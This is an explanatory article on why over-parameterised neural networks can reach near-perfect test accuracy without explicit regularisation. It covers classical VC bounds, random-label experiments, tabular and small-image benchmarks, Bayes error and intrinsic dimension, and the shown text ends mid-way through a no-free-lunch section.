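# Generalisation without explicit regularisation in over-parameterised networks: when and why test accuracy is near-perfect

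## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Over-parameterised neural networks have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their training examples exactly. Classical statistical theory does not guarantee that such a network will do well on new data, because a model that can fit any set of answers can memorise the examples and miss the pattern behind them. Yet on small tasks with few input features, these networks often classify new examples almost perfectly, even without the usual added safeguards against memorising. The data, the training method and the architecture (the number, size and wiring of the network's layers) all contribute to this result. Wrong labels or too few examples can reduce accuracy on new data, and a single excellent test score is weaker evidence of generalisation than it may seem.

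### Classifiers, weights and training

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness, each measured from 0 to 1. Every mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier marks out the part of the square that counts as good. The edge of that part is the decision boundary. This task is low-dimensional because it has only two input features, whereas a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

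A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, most often the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the correct labels of the training examples. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly finding which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moving all the weights a small step that way. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small batch of examples, and one pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Test examples come from the same source as the training examples but are not used in training.

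Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in 2016 that a ReLU network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d features. For 200 mangoes with two features each, 402 weights are enough. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 4,001 weights and constants on this task, about ten times as many, so it is *over-parameterised*. Such a network can *interpolate*, which means that its output matches the label of every training example, even when the label is wrong. If the shopper has written "bad" beside a good mango, the interpolating network classes that mango as bad.

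That slip of the pen is *label noise*, a label that differs from what the underlying rule would give. Other errors have a different cause. Suppose that, for every combination of colour and softness, one in twenty mangoes in the market is rotten inside. No rule based on colour and softness can then get below 5% error, and this minimum is the *Bayes error*. It also limits any theory of interpolation. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a network with zero training error on such data has a true error of at least 5%, so the gap between the two cannot shrink below 5 points, however many mangoes the shopper buys.

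*True accuracy* is the probability that the network correctly classifies a fresh example from the same source, here the next mango from the same market. We cannot observe it directly, so we estimate it with *test accuracy*, the share of a finite held-out set that the network classifies correctly. If the network gets 39 of 40 held-out mangoes right, its test accuracy is 97.5%.

### What classical theory guarantees

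Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the error on training examples is a good guide to the error on new ones. These conditions depend on the capacity of the model class, which is the set of all classifiers that some setting of the weights can produce. The standard measure of capacity for two-class problems is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* notes that a straight line can separate three points in the plane in every way, but not four, so straight lines have VC dimension 3.

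In the form found in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the result concerns a class with VC dimension k and a training set of m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples,

true error ≤ training error + √(2k · ln(em/k) / m) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where e is about 2.718. The two square roots bound the generalisation gap. A shopper who uses a straight line and 10,000 mangoes gets a gap of at most about 0.09 at 95% confidence. With 200 mangoes the same formula allows a gap of 0.48, which is hardly any use even for a straight line. The formula has to cover the worst possible source of data, and it pays for that generality.

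The first root grows with k and reaches 1.41 when k equals m. The bound is then vacuous, meaning that it holds for any classifier, because no error rate can exceed 1. At that point the class can fit every labelling of some training set of size m, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the classifier will generalise. Neural networks soon reach this regime as they get larger, because their VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

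Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, considered MNIST, which has 55,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. A first layer of 72 units is enough to make the VC bound vacuous, because its 56,448 weights outnumber the training images. Their network had 600 hidden units and about 471,000 weights, and the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million. It was trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and it misclassified 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of the test images.

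According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), the VC bound is already optimal among bounds that ignore both the data and the training algorithm, so a tighter derivation would not make it informative. But a vacuous bound does not mean that a network will generalise poorly. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires low capacity, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a class too rich for such a guarantee may still work well on the sources that people actually meet.

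The classical account could still hold if gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, so that the effective capacity is low although the nominal capacity is huge. In that case, it should be hard to train the network to fit labels that follow no pattern.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. Then they trained the same networks with the same settings on the true labels and on the random ones. Two of the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the whole image (a reduced version of Google's Inception and a small AlexNet). The others were fully connected, with one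 or three hidden layers of 512 units. All had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights.

They also trained networks with and without *explicit regularisation*, which is anything added to training to limit overfitting. For example, weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. The CIFAR-10 runs used weight decay and, for two of the networks, random crops.

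| Network | Test accuracy, true labels, regularised | Test accuracy, true labels, unregularised | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 83.00% * | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 53.35% * | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
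| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.39% * | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

\* Weight decay only.

Without regularisers, every network fitted the true training labels perfectly. The networks also fitted random labels almost perfectly, with the same learning-rate schedule and only modestly longer training. Test accuracy then fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. When only a fraction of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with that fraction. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy.

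So the effective capacity is also large. The same architecture, optimiser and settings produced 86% accuracy in one case and chance accuracy in the other, and only the labels differed. Any measure that depends only on the architecture has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Neither can uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output changes when one example is replaced, because its definition does not depend on how the labels relate to the images.

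Regularisation still made a difference in the experiment. On ImageNet with the true labels, turning off all three regularisers cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, and data augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded only that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. The fully connected networks also interpolated without regularisation, but they classified barely half the test images correctly, which is far better than chance and far from near-perfect. Interpolation is therefore compatible with both excellent and mediocre test accuracy, and something else must explain the difference.

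The experiment does not rule out every kind of bound. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much older theory already covers these results. One bound that Wilson uses gives each classifier h a prior weight P(h), fixed before seeing the data. For n examples and errors between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). This depends on the prior weight of the classifier that training found, not on the size of the class. If short descriptions get high prior weight, a network that compresses to a small file has a tight bound however many parameters it has. Bounds of this kind have limited the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. Dziugaite and Roy obtained limits of 16–22% for randomly perturbed versions of their MNIST networks, whose measured test error was about 3%. On random labels their bound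 was above 1, as it should be.

Wilson also shows that a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits both structured data and pure noise. The behaviour is therefore not peculiar to neural networks, which fairly corrects the more dramatic readings of the 2016 paper. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly holds that the classical bounds can be valid but numerically loose for interpolating models. But the newer bounds certify a network only after training has found it, and they don't explain why training ends at a compressible network when so many others fit the examples equally well.

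### What is left when the regularisers are off

*Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training method to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others, although the loss does not distinguish between them. For example, if a model has two weights and one training condition, w₁ + w₂ = 2, infinitely many pairs satisfy it. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues showed the same for linear models in general. They also warned against relying too heavily on this result to explain generalisation, because on MNIST a change to the inputs halved the test error of a minimum-norm model while its norm rose from about 220 to 390.

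Several related terms describe what may steer the choice:

- The *margin* is the distance from a training example to the decision boundary. If the boundary runs at softness 0.5 for every colour, a mango of softness 0.45 has a margin of 0.05. Under some conditions gradient descent favours boundaries with large margins.
- *Simplicity bias* is a tendency to produce functions with short descriptions or smooth boundaries more often than complicated ones, such as one straight cut through the mangoes where a winding curve would fit them just as well.
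- *Initialisation scale* is the size of the random starting weights. Dziugaite and Roy drew theirs with a standard deviation of 0.04; a value of 0.4 would be a tenfold larger scale.
- A *random interpolator* is a network whose weights come from random draws, kept only if it fits the whole training set. One could draw weights for ten mangoes over and over and throw away every network that gets a mango wrong. No gradient descent takes place, which makes the method a useful comparison.

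Training without explicit regularisation is therefore still restrained, because every run needs a step size, a batch size and a stopping time, and each can influence which solution the run reaches. The evidence on batch size is mixed. Dziugaite and Roy cite work in which large batches led to worse generalisation, while Wilson cites a later study in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent for large image networks. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that whether a network keeps the effect of the scale of its starting weights depends on the number of updates, the batch size, the learning rate and the regularisation.

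According to the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, so early stopping can help a great deal with noisy labels and usually adds little with clean, separable classes. In the unregularised ImageNet run, the best test accuracy during training was 63.16%, against 59.80% at the end. Zhang and colleagues called this only a potential gain, because a stopping point chosen by test accuracy has to be evaluated on a separate test set. They saw no gain on CIFAR-10.

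Input scaling and normalisation layers are easier to overlook because many people regard them as routine preparation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the team subtracted each image's mean and divided by its standard deviation before training. Batch normalisation, which rescales the responses inside the network over each batch, raised the small Inception network's test accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. A network reported as using no dropout, weight decay or augmentation may still have several of these restraints.

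### Two separate questions

The puzzle consists of two questions. The first is why an unregularised, interpolating network can have high true accuracy at all, given that other settings of the same weights also fit the training set but fail on new data. The second is why a high reported test accuracy may not show that the true accuracy is high.

Two sources of chance make the evidence harder to interpret. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples and the other chance events in a training run. Networks trained with seeds 0 and 1 may agree on all 200 training mangoes but disagree about a new one near the boundary. A *data split* divides a data set into training and test examples. If the shopper sets aside 40 of 240 mangoes for testing, another shuffle puts different mangoes, perhaps harder ones, among the 40.

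Small test sets add to the uncertainty. A network with a true accuracy of 95% classifies all 40 test mangoes correctly about one time in eight. *Generalization in Classification* estimates that, in the worst case, about 10,000 test examples are needed to measure an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence; fewer are needed when errors are rare. That calculation assumes one fixed network and a test set that played no part in choosing it.

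## How unregularised networks score on small data sets

An excellent score on one small data set is weak evidence that a network generalises well. In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) ran the same network on 116 data sets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive whose tables come from fields such as agriculture, credit scoring, health and engineering. Earlier work on why over-parameterised networks generalise had relied on a few image collections with tens of thousands of examples and very few wrong labels. The UCI tables are smaller and often noisy. The median set has 601 training examples, 15 features and 3 classes, and the smallest has 10 examples.

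### One fixed network on 116 tables

Olson and colleagues chose one design in advance and used it for every data set: 10 hidden layers of 100 units, trained for 200 epochs with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The network averaged about 155 parameters per training example. It usually interpolated the training data after a couple of dozen epochs, but training continued for all 200. A second version used 15% dropout.

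They compared both versions with a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. The random forest was a strong baseline because an earlier study of 147 classifiers on the same collection had ranked random forests first. To score each method, they used cross-validation, in which each part of a data set takes a turn as the test set.

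The random forest beat the unregularised network on 72 of the 116 data sets. Its average lead over all the sets was 2.4 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over the network with dropout was 1.5 points. Dropout therefore improved the network's accuracy by less than one point on average, and that improvement was not significant. Dropout helped most on sets where the forest scored between 75% and 85%.

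On individual data sets, either method could win by a wide margin. On monks-2, an artificial puzzle whose labels follow an exact logical rule, the network scored 90.3% and the forest 62.9%. Always predicting the more common class would have scored 65.0%. The rule depends on how many features take a particular value, which is probably hard for trees to learn because they look at one feature at a time. The network still got about one case in ten wrong, even though the problem has no noise.

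Olson and colleagues published the individual accuracies only as points in a scatter plot, so the paper contains no count of near-perfect scores. They report that the data sets in the top right corner of the plot, where both methods score highest, have low Bayes error and the smallest gap between the network and the random forest. The network did well where the classes hardly overlap, but so did the random forest, which uses neither gradient descent nor layers.

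A NIPS reviewer of *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018) pointed out that the networks were statistically inferior to the random forest and called the absence of a collapse "a rather weak finding". That is fair if the question is which method to use on a small tabular data set. The absence of a collapse matters more for the puzzle of why networks that fit their training data perfectly still generalise, because with 155 parameters per example the classical bounds allow accuracy no better than guessing. Olson and colleagues attributed the stability to averaging among sub-networks inside the trained network, and illustrated this on noisy two-dimensional data.

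### Small image sets, from scratch

Photographs are a harder test because every pixel is a feature. Linse and Martinetz (2022), in *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data and without Explicit Regularization*, trained three convolutional networks with 11 million, 43 million and 140 million weights. They started from random weights and used no augmentation, weight decay or dropout. Most of the tasks required fine distinctions, such as telling one aircraft model from another, with 10 to 67 training images per class. Every network reached zero training error.

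When trained on all the training images, the best of the three networks correctly classified 30.0% of test images among 200 kinds of bird, 68.8% among 100 aircraft models, 54.9% among 102 kinds of flower and 24.3% among 196 car models. These scores are far from perfect but good for the amount of data. Guessing would give 1% or less, and no theory of pure memorisation would predict such results. Linse and Martinetz compared them with older classifiers built on hand-designed image features, which scored lower on the birds (5.0%) and aircraft (48.7%) but nearly three times as high on the cars (69.5%).

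The next experiment used only two classes from a broader collection, aeroplanes and motorbikes. The largest network reached about 95% with 20 training images per class, and all three networks reached about 99% with 200 training samples. The same networks, with the same settings and no regularisers, had scored 24% or less on car models. Near-perfect accuracy was possible here because the two classes were easy to tell apart, even though each image had about 150,000 input values.

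In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained networks on subsets of four image collections, from the full set down to a few examples per class. On ImageNet with about 2.3 images per class, a network with 16 times the usual number of weights did no worse than the standard one. Overfitting made the loss on held-out images climb steeply while the error rate stayed roughly flat, because the networks became too confident in their answers but mostly did not change them. Rescaling the outputs by a single number, fitted on held-out examples, largely corrected this. A rising test loss is therefore poor evidence that an unregularised classifier is losing accuracy.

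### Tuned regularisation on 40 tables

Olson and colleagues tried only one dropout rate, which leaves open what a serious search for the right regularisers would have found. The main counter-evidence on tabular data comes from such a search, reported by Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*. They used one network, with 9 layers of 512 units each, on 40 data sets of between 452 and 416,188 examples. They set the learning rate and similar choices to suit the unregularised network. For each data set, an automated search of up to four days then picked a combination of regularisers, which they called a cocktail, from 13 techniques.

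Kadra and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, so that a high score on a common class could not hide failure on a rare one. The cocktail of regularisers beat the plain network on 35 of the 40 sets. It also beat XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees, on 26 sets and lost to it on 12. Gradient boosting adds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Kadra and colleagues presented this as the first large, carefully tuned comparison in which neural networks significantly outperformed boosted trees on tabular data.

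The plain network still scored higher than the tuned XGBoost on 15 of the 40 sets, nearly the same share on which Olson's network had done at least as well as the random forest.

In the scores that Kadra and colleagues published for all 40 data sets, the unregularised network exceeded 99% on three and 95% on nine. The three data sets cover pixels to classify by colour as skin or not skin, a chess endgame, and sensor readings from the space shuttle. They appear first in this selection, where the column counts are the feature counts that Kadra and colleagues list.

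| Data set | Examples / columns | Plain network | With dropout | With cocktail | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skin-seg (skin pixels) | 245,057 / 4 | 99.97% | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgame) | 3,196 / 37 | 99.70% | 99.85% | 99.85% | 99.85% |
| shuttle (sensor readings) | 58,000 / 10 | 99.48% | 99.89% | 99.95% | 98.56% |
| car (ratings of cars) | 1,728 / 7 | 97.44% | 99.69% | 99.59% | 92.38% |
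| phoneme (speech sounds) | 5,404 / 6 | 87.51% | 88.39% | 86.62% | 87.97% |
| blood (blood donors) | 748 / 5 | 67.84% | 68.42% | 67.62% | 62.28% |
| jannis | 83,733 / 55 | 51.51% | 55.12% | 65.29% | 55.23% |
| arrhythmia (heart recordings) | 452 / 280 | 37.99% | 38.70% | 61.46% | 48.78% |

Each figure comes from one split and one seed, so small differences mean little. On the chess endgame, dropout added 0.15 points, which is about one of the 640 test positions.

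### Networks, trees and pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks seldom include a network with no regularisation. The "vanilla" network in *MultiTab* (2025) has a normalisation step and a dropout rate that the hyperparameter search can set anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The standard baseline in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning* (2026) also uses dropout. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) The newer results therefore show how well networks can perform on tabular data, but provide much less evidence about how they perform without regularisation.

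*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the best-known leaderboard, uses 51 of the 1,053 data sets its creators reviewed from earlier benchmarks. It excludes data generated by a deterministic function, such as the monks-2 puzzle, on which a classifier could in principle be perfect. Models are ranked by Elo, the rating system from chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. The ratings are based on wins, so they cannot be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

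Erickson and colleagues reported in 2025 that boosted trees from the CatBoost library performed best when each model got ordinary tuning. When they ensembled each model by combining the predictions of many differently configured copies, neural networks were the strongest single models on average.

By September 2026 the leaders were pretrained models. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network of 220 million parameters whose makers train it in advance on synthetic tables. To classify a new table it takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the remaining rows in one pass, with no further adjustment of its weights. Its preference for some solutions over others therefore comes from the synthetic tables, whereas an ordinary network has to get it from a single training run on the data at hand. These are the Elo ratings for TabArena's 38 classification sets:

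| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,845 | – | – |
| RealMLP (fully connected network) | 1,230 | 1,390 | 1,461 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,372 | 1,386 | 1,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,182 | 1,370 | 1,411 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,220 | 1,334 | 1,359 |

Tuning and ensembling raise RealMLP's score by 231 points and CatBoost's by 23. With default settings, CatBoost should beat RealMLP about 69% of the time. After tuning and ensembling both, RealMLP should win about 59% of the time, a modest lead, and the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. TabPFN-3.5 should beat the tuned and ensembled RealMLP about nine times in ten, and it takes about 2 seconds to fit per 1,000 rows, compared with about 48 minutes for RealMLP's search.

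On a second benchmark, BeyondArena, Prior Labs found that tuned and ensembled MLPs, which learn each table from scratch, still scored highest on large tables and on tables whose test rows come from a later period or an unseen group, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matched them when tables above 100,000 rows were left out. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), a study of soil data, gives similar evidence for small tables, although its tasks were to predict quantities rather than classes. A plain MLP did not beat a random forest in that study, while TabPFN beat the forest on 36 of the 48 tasks with few features.

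### What regularisation adds, in points

Dropout alone adds a little under one point of accuracy on a typical table. Olson and colleagues found this on 116 data sets, and the median gain on Kadra's 40 is 0.8 points, though dropout lowered the score on 8 of them. The cocktails add more, with a median gain of 2.7 points and a mean of 4.8. A single fraud-detection set accounts for about one point of that mean. The plain network scored 50% on it, as a classifier does when it puts every case in one class, and the cocktail raised this to 92.5%. Some of the cocktails' gain also comes from changes that are not explicit regularisation in the narrow sense, because the search could add batch normalisation, change the network's wiring or average several stages of training.

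Regularisation can help more on images, as in the ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues. On tabular data, the gain depends heavily on how accurate the plain network already is. The regularisation cocktail had a median gain of 0.5 points on the nine data sets in Kadra's collection where the plain network exceeded 95%, and 4.8 points on the other 31. This is partly because a network at 99.7% can gain at most 0.3 points. On the three data sets where the plain network exceeded 99%, the cocktail changed the score by −0.02, +0.15 and +0.47 points, which is negligible in practice.

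The cocktail also tended to help more on wider tables. The median gain was 0.6 points on the 14 tables with 20 or fewer columns and 4.4 points on the 26 wider ones. The cutoff of 20 is arbitrary, but the contrast remains if it is moved to 22, which raises the lower median to 1.1. The cocktail did worse than no regularisation on five tables, all with 20 or fewer columns, and added 23 points on the arrhythmia table, which has 452 examples and 280 columns. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) likewise found that dropout generally helped predict survival on a medical data set with 295 cases and 4,912 features.

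Regularisation can help just as little when the features barely distinguish the classes. In *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026), stronger regularisation raised a network's accuracy in choosing among 14 diagnoses from 13.5% to 14.3%, still well below that of a random forest.

On the car table, dropout raised the score from 97.4% to 99.7%, a small gain in points but an eightfold cut in errors. The car ratings follow a fixed decision scheme, so there is no noise to overfit. Dropout still helped when the network had fewer than 1,400 examples to learn from, even though the labels were clean.

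Few columns and clean-looking data do not guarantee a high score. Phoneme has 6 columns and more than 5,000 examples, and blood has 5 columns. None of the eight methods that Kadra and colleagues tabulated, including trees, scored above 89% on phoneme or 69% on blood. Such different methods reached about the same level on each data set, so the limit probably lies in the data.

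## What the data must be like

Near-perfect true accuracy requires classes that hardly overlap, enough training examples to cover the input space, and a rule that the learner favours. Class overlap limits the accuracy of every classifier. Denser coverage can partly make up for a rule that the learner favours less, and vice versa. The phoneme and blood datasets probably do not allow near-perfect true accuracy.

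### Class overlap sets the ceiling

Suppose that good and bad mangoes are equally common, and that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres of the two clouds are a distance D apart. The best boundary runs halfway between the centres, at right angles to the line joining them. A mango falls on the wrong side if it lies more than D/2 from its own centre in the direction of the other. The best possible accuracy is therefore Φ(D/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives 84.1% for D = 2, 97.7% for D = 4 and 99.87% for D = 6. A true accuracy of 99% requires D of about 4.65.

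The formula does not include the number of features, but that number often affects D. If each of d independent features puts the class centres one standard deviation apart, then D = √d, so the highest possible accuracy is 84.1% with 4 features, 97.7% with 16 and 99.87% with 36. A feature unrelated to the class does not increase D. *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) finds more generally that points in many dimensions are often easy to separate with a linear boundary, although high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning.

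Let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. For clouds of any shape, the Bayes error is the average of min{η(x), 1 − η(x)} over all inputs. For the market in which one mango in twenty is rotten inside, this gives the 5% already mentioned. Near-perfect accuracy is possible only if η is close to 0 or 1 for almost every input that occurs. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from the formula for the Bayes error in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, and note that real data sets often have well-separated classes. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, for example, a large image network called the Vision Transformer had a test error of 0.05%.

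The ceiling is hard to measure because calculating it exactly requires the class distributions, which people rarely know (*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, 2025). One way round this is to have many people label each example and estimate η from their disagreement. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes using such estimates to check suspiciously high scores, since a network that beats the ceiling may have overfitted the test set. But the estimate depends on who labels the examples and which version they see. For CIFAR-10, it was higher than the Vision Transformer's test error, which should not happen. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to the labelling, because about 50 people per image had judged the shrunken photographs, whereas the original labels effectively came from the full-size ones.

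A classifier can also exceed the Bayes accuracy by luck on one sampled set of labels. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests models on data with known class probabilities, distinguishes this accuracy from expected accuracy, which cannot exceed the Bayes accuracy. A perfect score on 40 test mangoes is therefore weak evidence that the classes do not overlap, because with D = 4 the best possible classifier gets all 40 right about 40% of the time.

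### Separated classes still need dense examples

A perfect classifier exists in principle if the classes are at least some fixed distance apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Assigning each input to the class whose region is nearest is then always correct, because an input from class A is at distance 0 from region A and at least 2r from every other region. The answer stays correct if the input shifts by less than r.

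Yang and colleagues then looked for such gaps in real images. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.812 on MNIST and 0.220 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they had to remove 3 bad examples out of 73,257 to find a clear gap. These are finite samples, so rarer images of different classes could lie closer together.

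Building the perfect classifier requires knowing the whole region of each class, but a learner has only examples. To see how many examples are enough, consider the mango square again and assume that good and bad mangoes are always at least 0.2 apart. Divide the square into 8 × 8 = 64 cells with sides of 0.125. Each cell has a diagonal of 0.177, so two mangoes in the same cell must belong to the same class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new mango the label of the most similar training mango. If the new mango's cell contains a training mango, its nearest neighbour is at most 0.177 away and must have the right label.

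Errors can therefore occur only in empty cells. If 300 training mangoes fall independently and uniformly over the cells, a given cell is empty with probability (63/64)³⁰⁰, or about 0.9%. The nearest-neighbour rule then has an average accuracy of about 99%, and probably higher, because many mangoes in empty cells still have a nearest neighbour of their own class. With 100 training mangoes, a given cell is empty with probability 21%.

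Real mangoes are not spread evenly across the cells. A cell that receives a share p of all mangoes adds at most p(1 − p)³⁰⁰ to the expected error, which is never more than 1/(300e). The expected error over all 64 cells is therefore at most 7.8%, however the mangoes are spread. Guaranteeing an expected error of at most 1% for every possible spread takes about 2,350 training mangoes.

Each extra feature multiplies the number of cells, and the cells must also shrink to keep their diagonal below 0.2:

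| Features | Cells | Evenly spread examples that leave 1% of cells empty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | about 290 |
| 3 | 729 | about 3,400 |
| 5 | 248,832 | about 1.1 million |
| 10 | about 10¹² | about 5 × 10¹² |

Near-perfect accuracy on two or three clean features is therefore unsurprising, and methods other than neural networks can achieve it. This argument does not extend to ten features. Yet the plain network of Kadra and colleagues scored above 99% on the chess endgame dataset, whose 3,196 examples are far too few to fill a space with 37 columns.

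The argument does not always need a full grid. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* that a nearest-neighbour rule is perfect, even with one training example per class, if any two examples of the same class are closer together than any two examples of different classes. Image sets do not meet this condition in pixel space. Park and colleagues found that images of the same class could differ by the maximum of 1.0 at some pixel, well above the gaps between classes. With distance measured as the largest difference at any pixel, the nearest-neighbour rule misclassified 21% of MNIST test digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. This measure is harsh, because a single pixel can decide it, but the result shows that a gap between classes guarantees little by itself.

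Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, proposes an intermediate, less demanding assumption, that an image class consists of several clusters, each containing only that class, as flowers divide into roses, poppies and tulips. If the clusters are compact, the training set needs an example from each, so the number of examples needed depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of cells. Carbonnelle found that networks that generalised well distinguished such subclasses even though their training labels named only the broad class.

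### Intrinsic dimension

The *intrinsic dimension* of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe where its points lie. Suppose ten instruments measure each mango, but ripeness alone determines all ten readings. The points then lie on a curve in a ten-dimensional cube. If the curve is the straight diagonal between opposite corners, 16 pieces shorter than 0.2 cover it, whereas covering the whole cube takes 10¹² cells. About 70 evenly spread mangoes leave only 1% of the pieces empty on average.

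Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension, m, of common image sets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵐ, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate gives an estimate of m. The estimates were 7–13 for MNIST (784 pixels), 13–26 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 input values) and 26–43 for ImageNet (150,528 input values). Each range covers estimates made with different numbers of neighbours.

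To test how intrinsic dimension affects learning, they used a network that generates pictures of two dog breeds from a list of 128 numbers. They controlled the pictures' intrinsic dimension by letting only 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of the numbers vary, then trained image classifiers until these fitted every training example. The more numbers varied, the more training images the classifiers needed to reach a given test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the intrinsic dimension unchanged, made almost no difference.

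Enlarging a picture by repeating its pixels adds inputs but no variation, so the intrinsic dimension stays the same. Adding ten columns of independent noise would raise it by ten. When Pope and colleagues tested real image sets, the number of examples needed generally rose with the estimated intrinsic dimension, but some of the learning curves crossed when there were few examples. They concluded that intrinsic dimension affects how many examples are needed but is not the only influence.

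The intrinsic dimension is also too large for the coverage argument to work. If it is around ten for MNIST, a grid like the one above has far more cells than the 60,000 training images could fill, yet networks classify the digits almost perfectly. Filling that many cells would be needed only for the most irregular boundary that fits between the classes, and real boundaries are much simpler.

Labels may depend on fewer variables than the data do. For example, a table may have ten independent columns and a label that depends only on the sum of two of them. A nearest-neighbour rule measures distance over all ten columns, so the eight irrelevant ones affect which rows count as nearest. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), methods that treat all input directions alike can exploit a low intrinsic dimension, but two-layer networks can also find the few directions on which a label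 depends. This is one of the clearer cases in which a network can do better than a rule based on similarity.

### Why no learner wins on every rule

Without an assumption about the rule that assigns labels, training examples contain no information about the labels of other inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are either tasty or not. Each bowl has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A learner sees the labels of six kinds and must predict the other two, which have four possible labellings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two and none right under the last, so its average accuracy over the four labellings is 50%.

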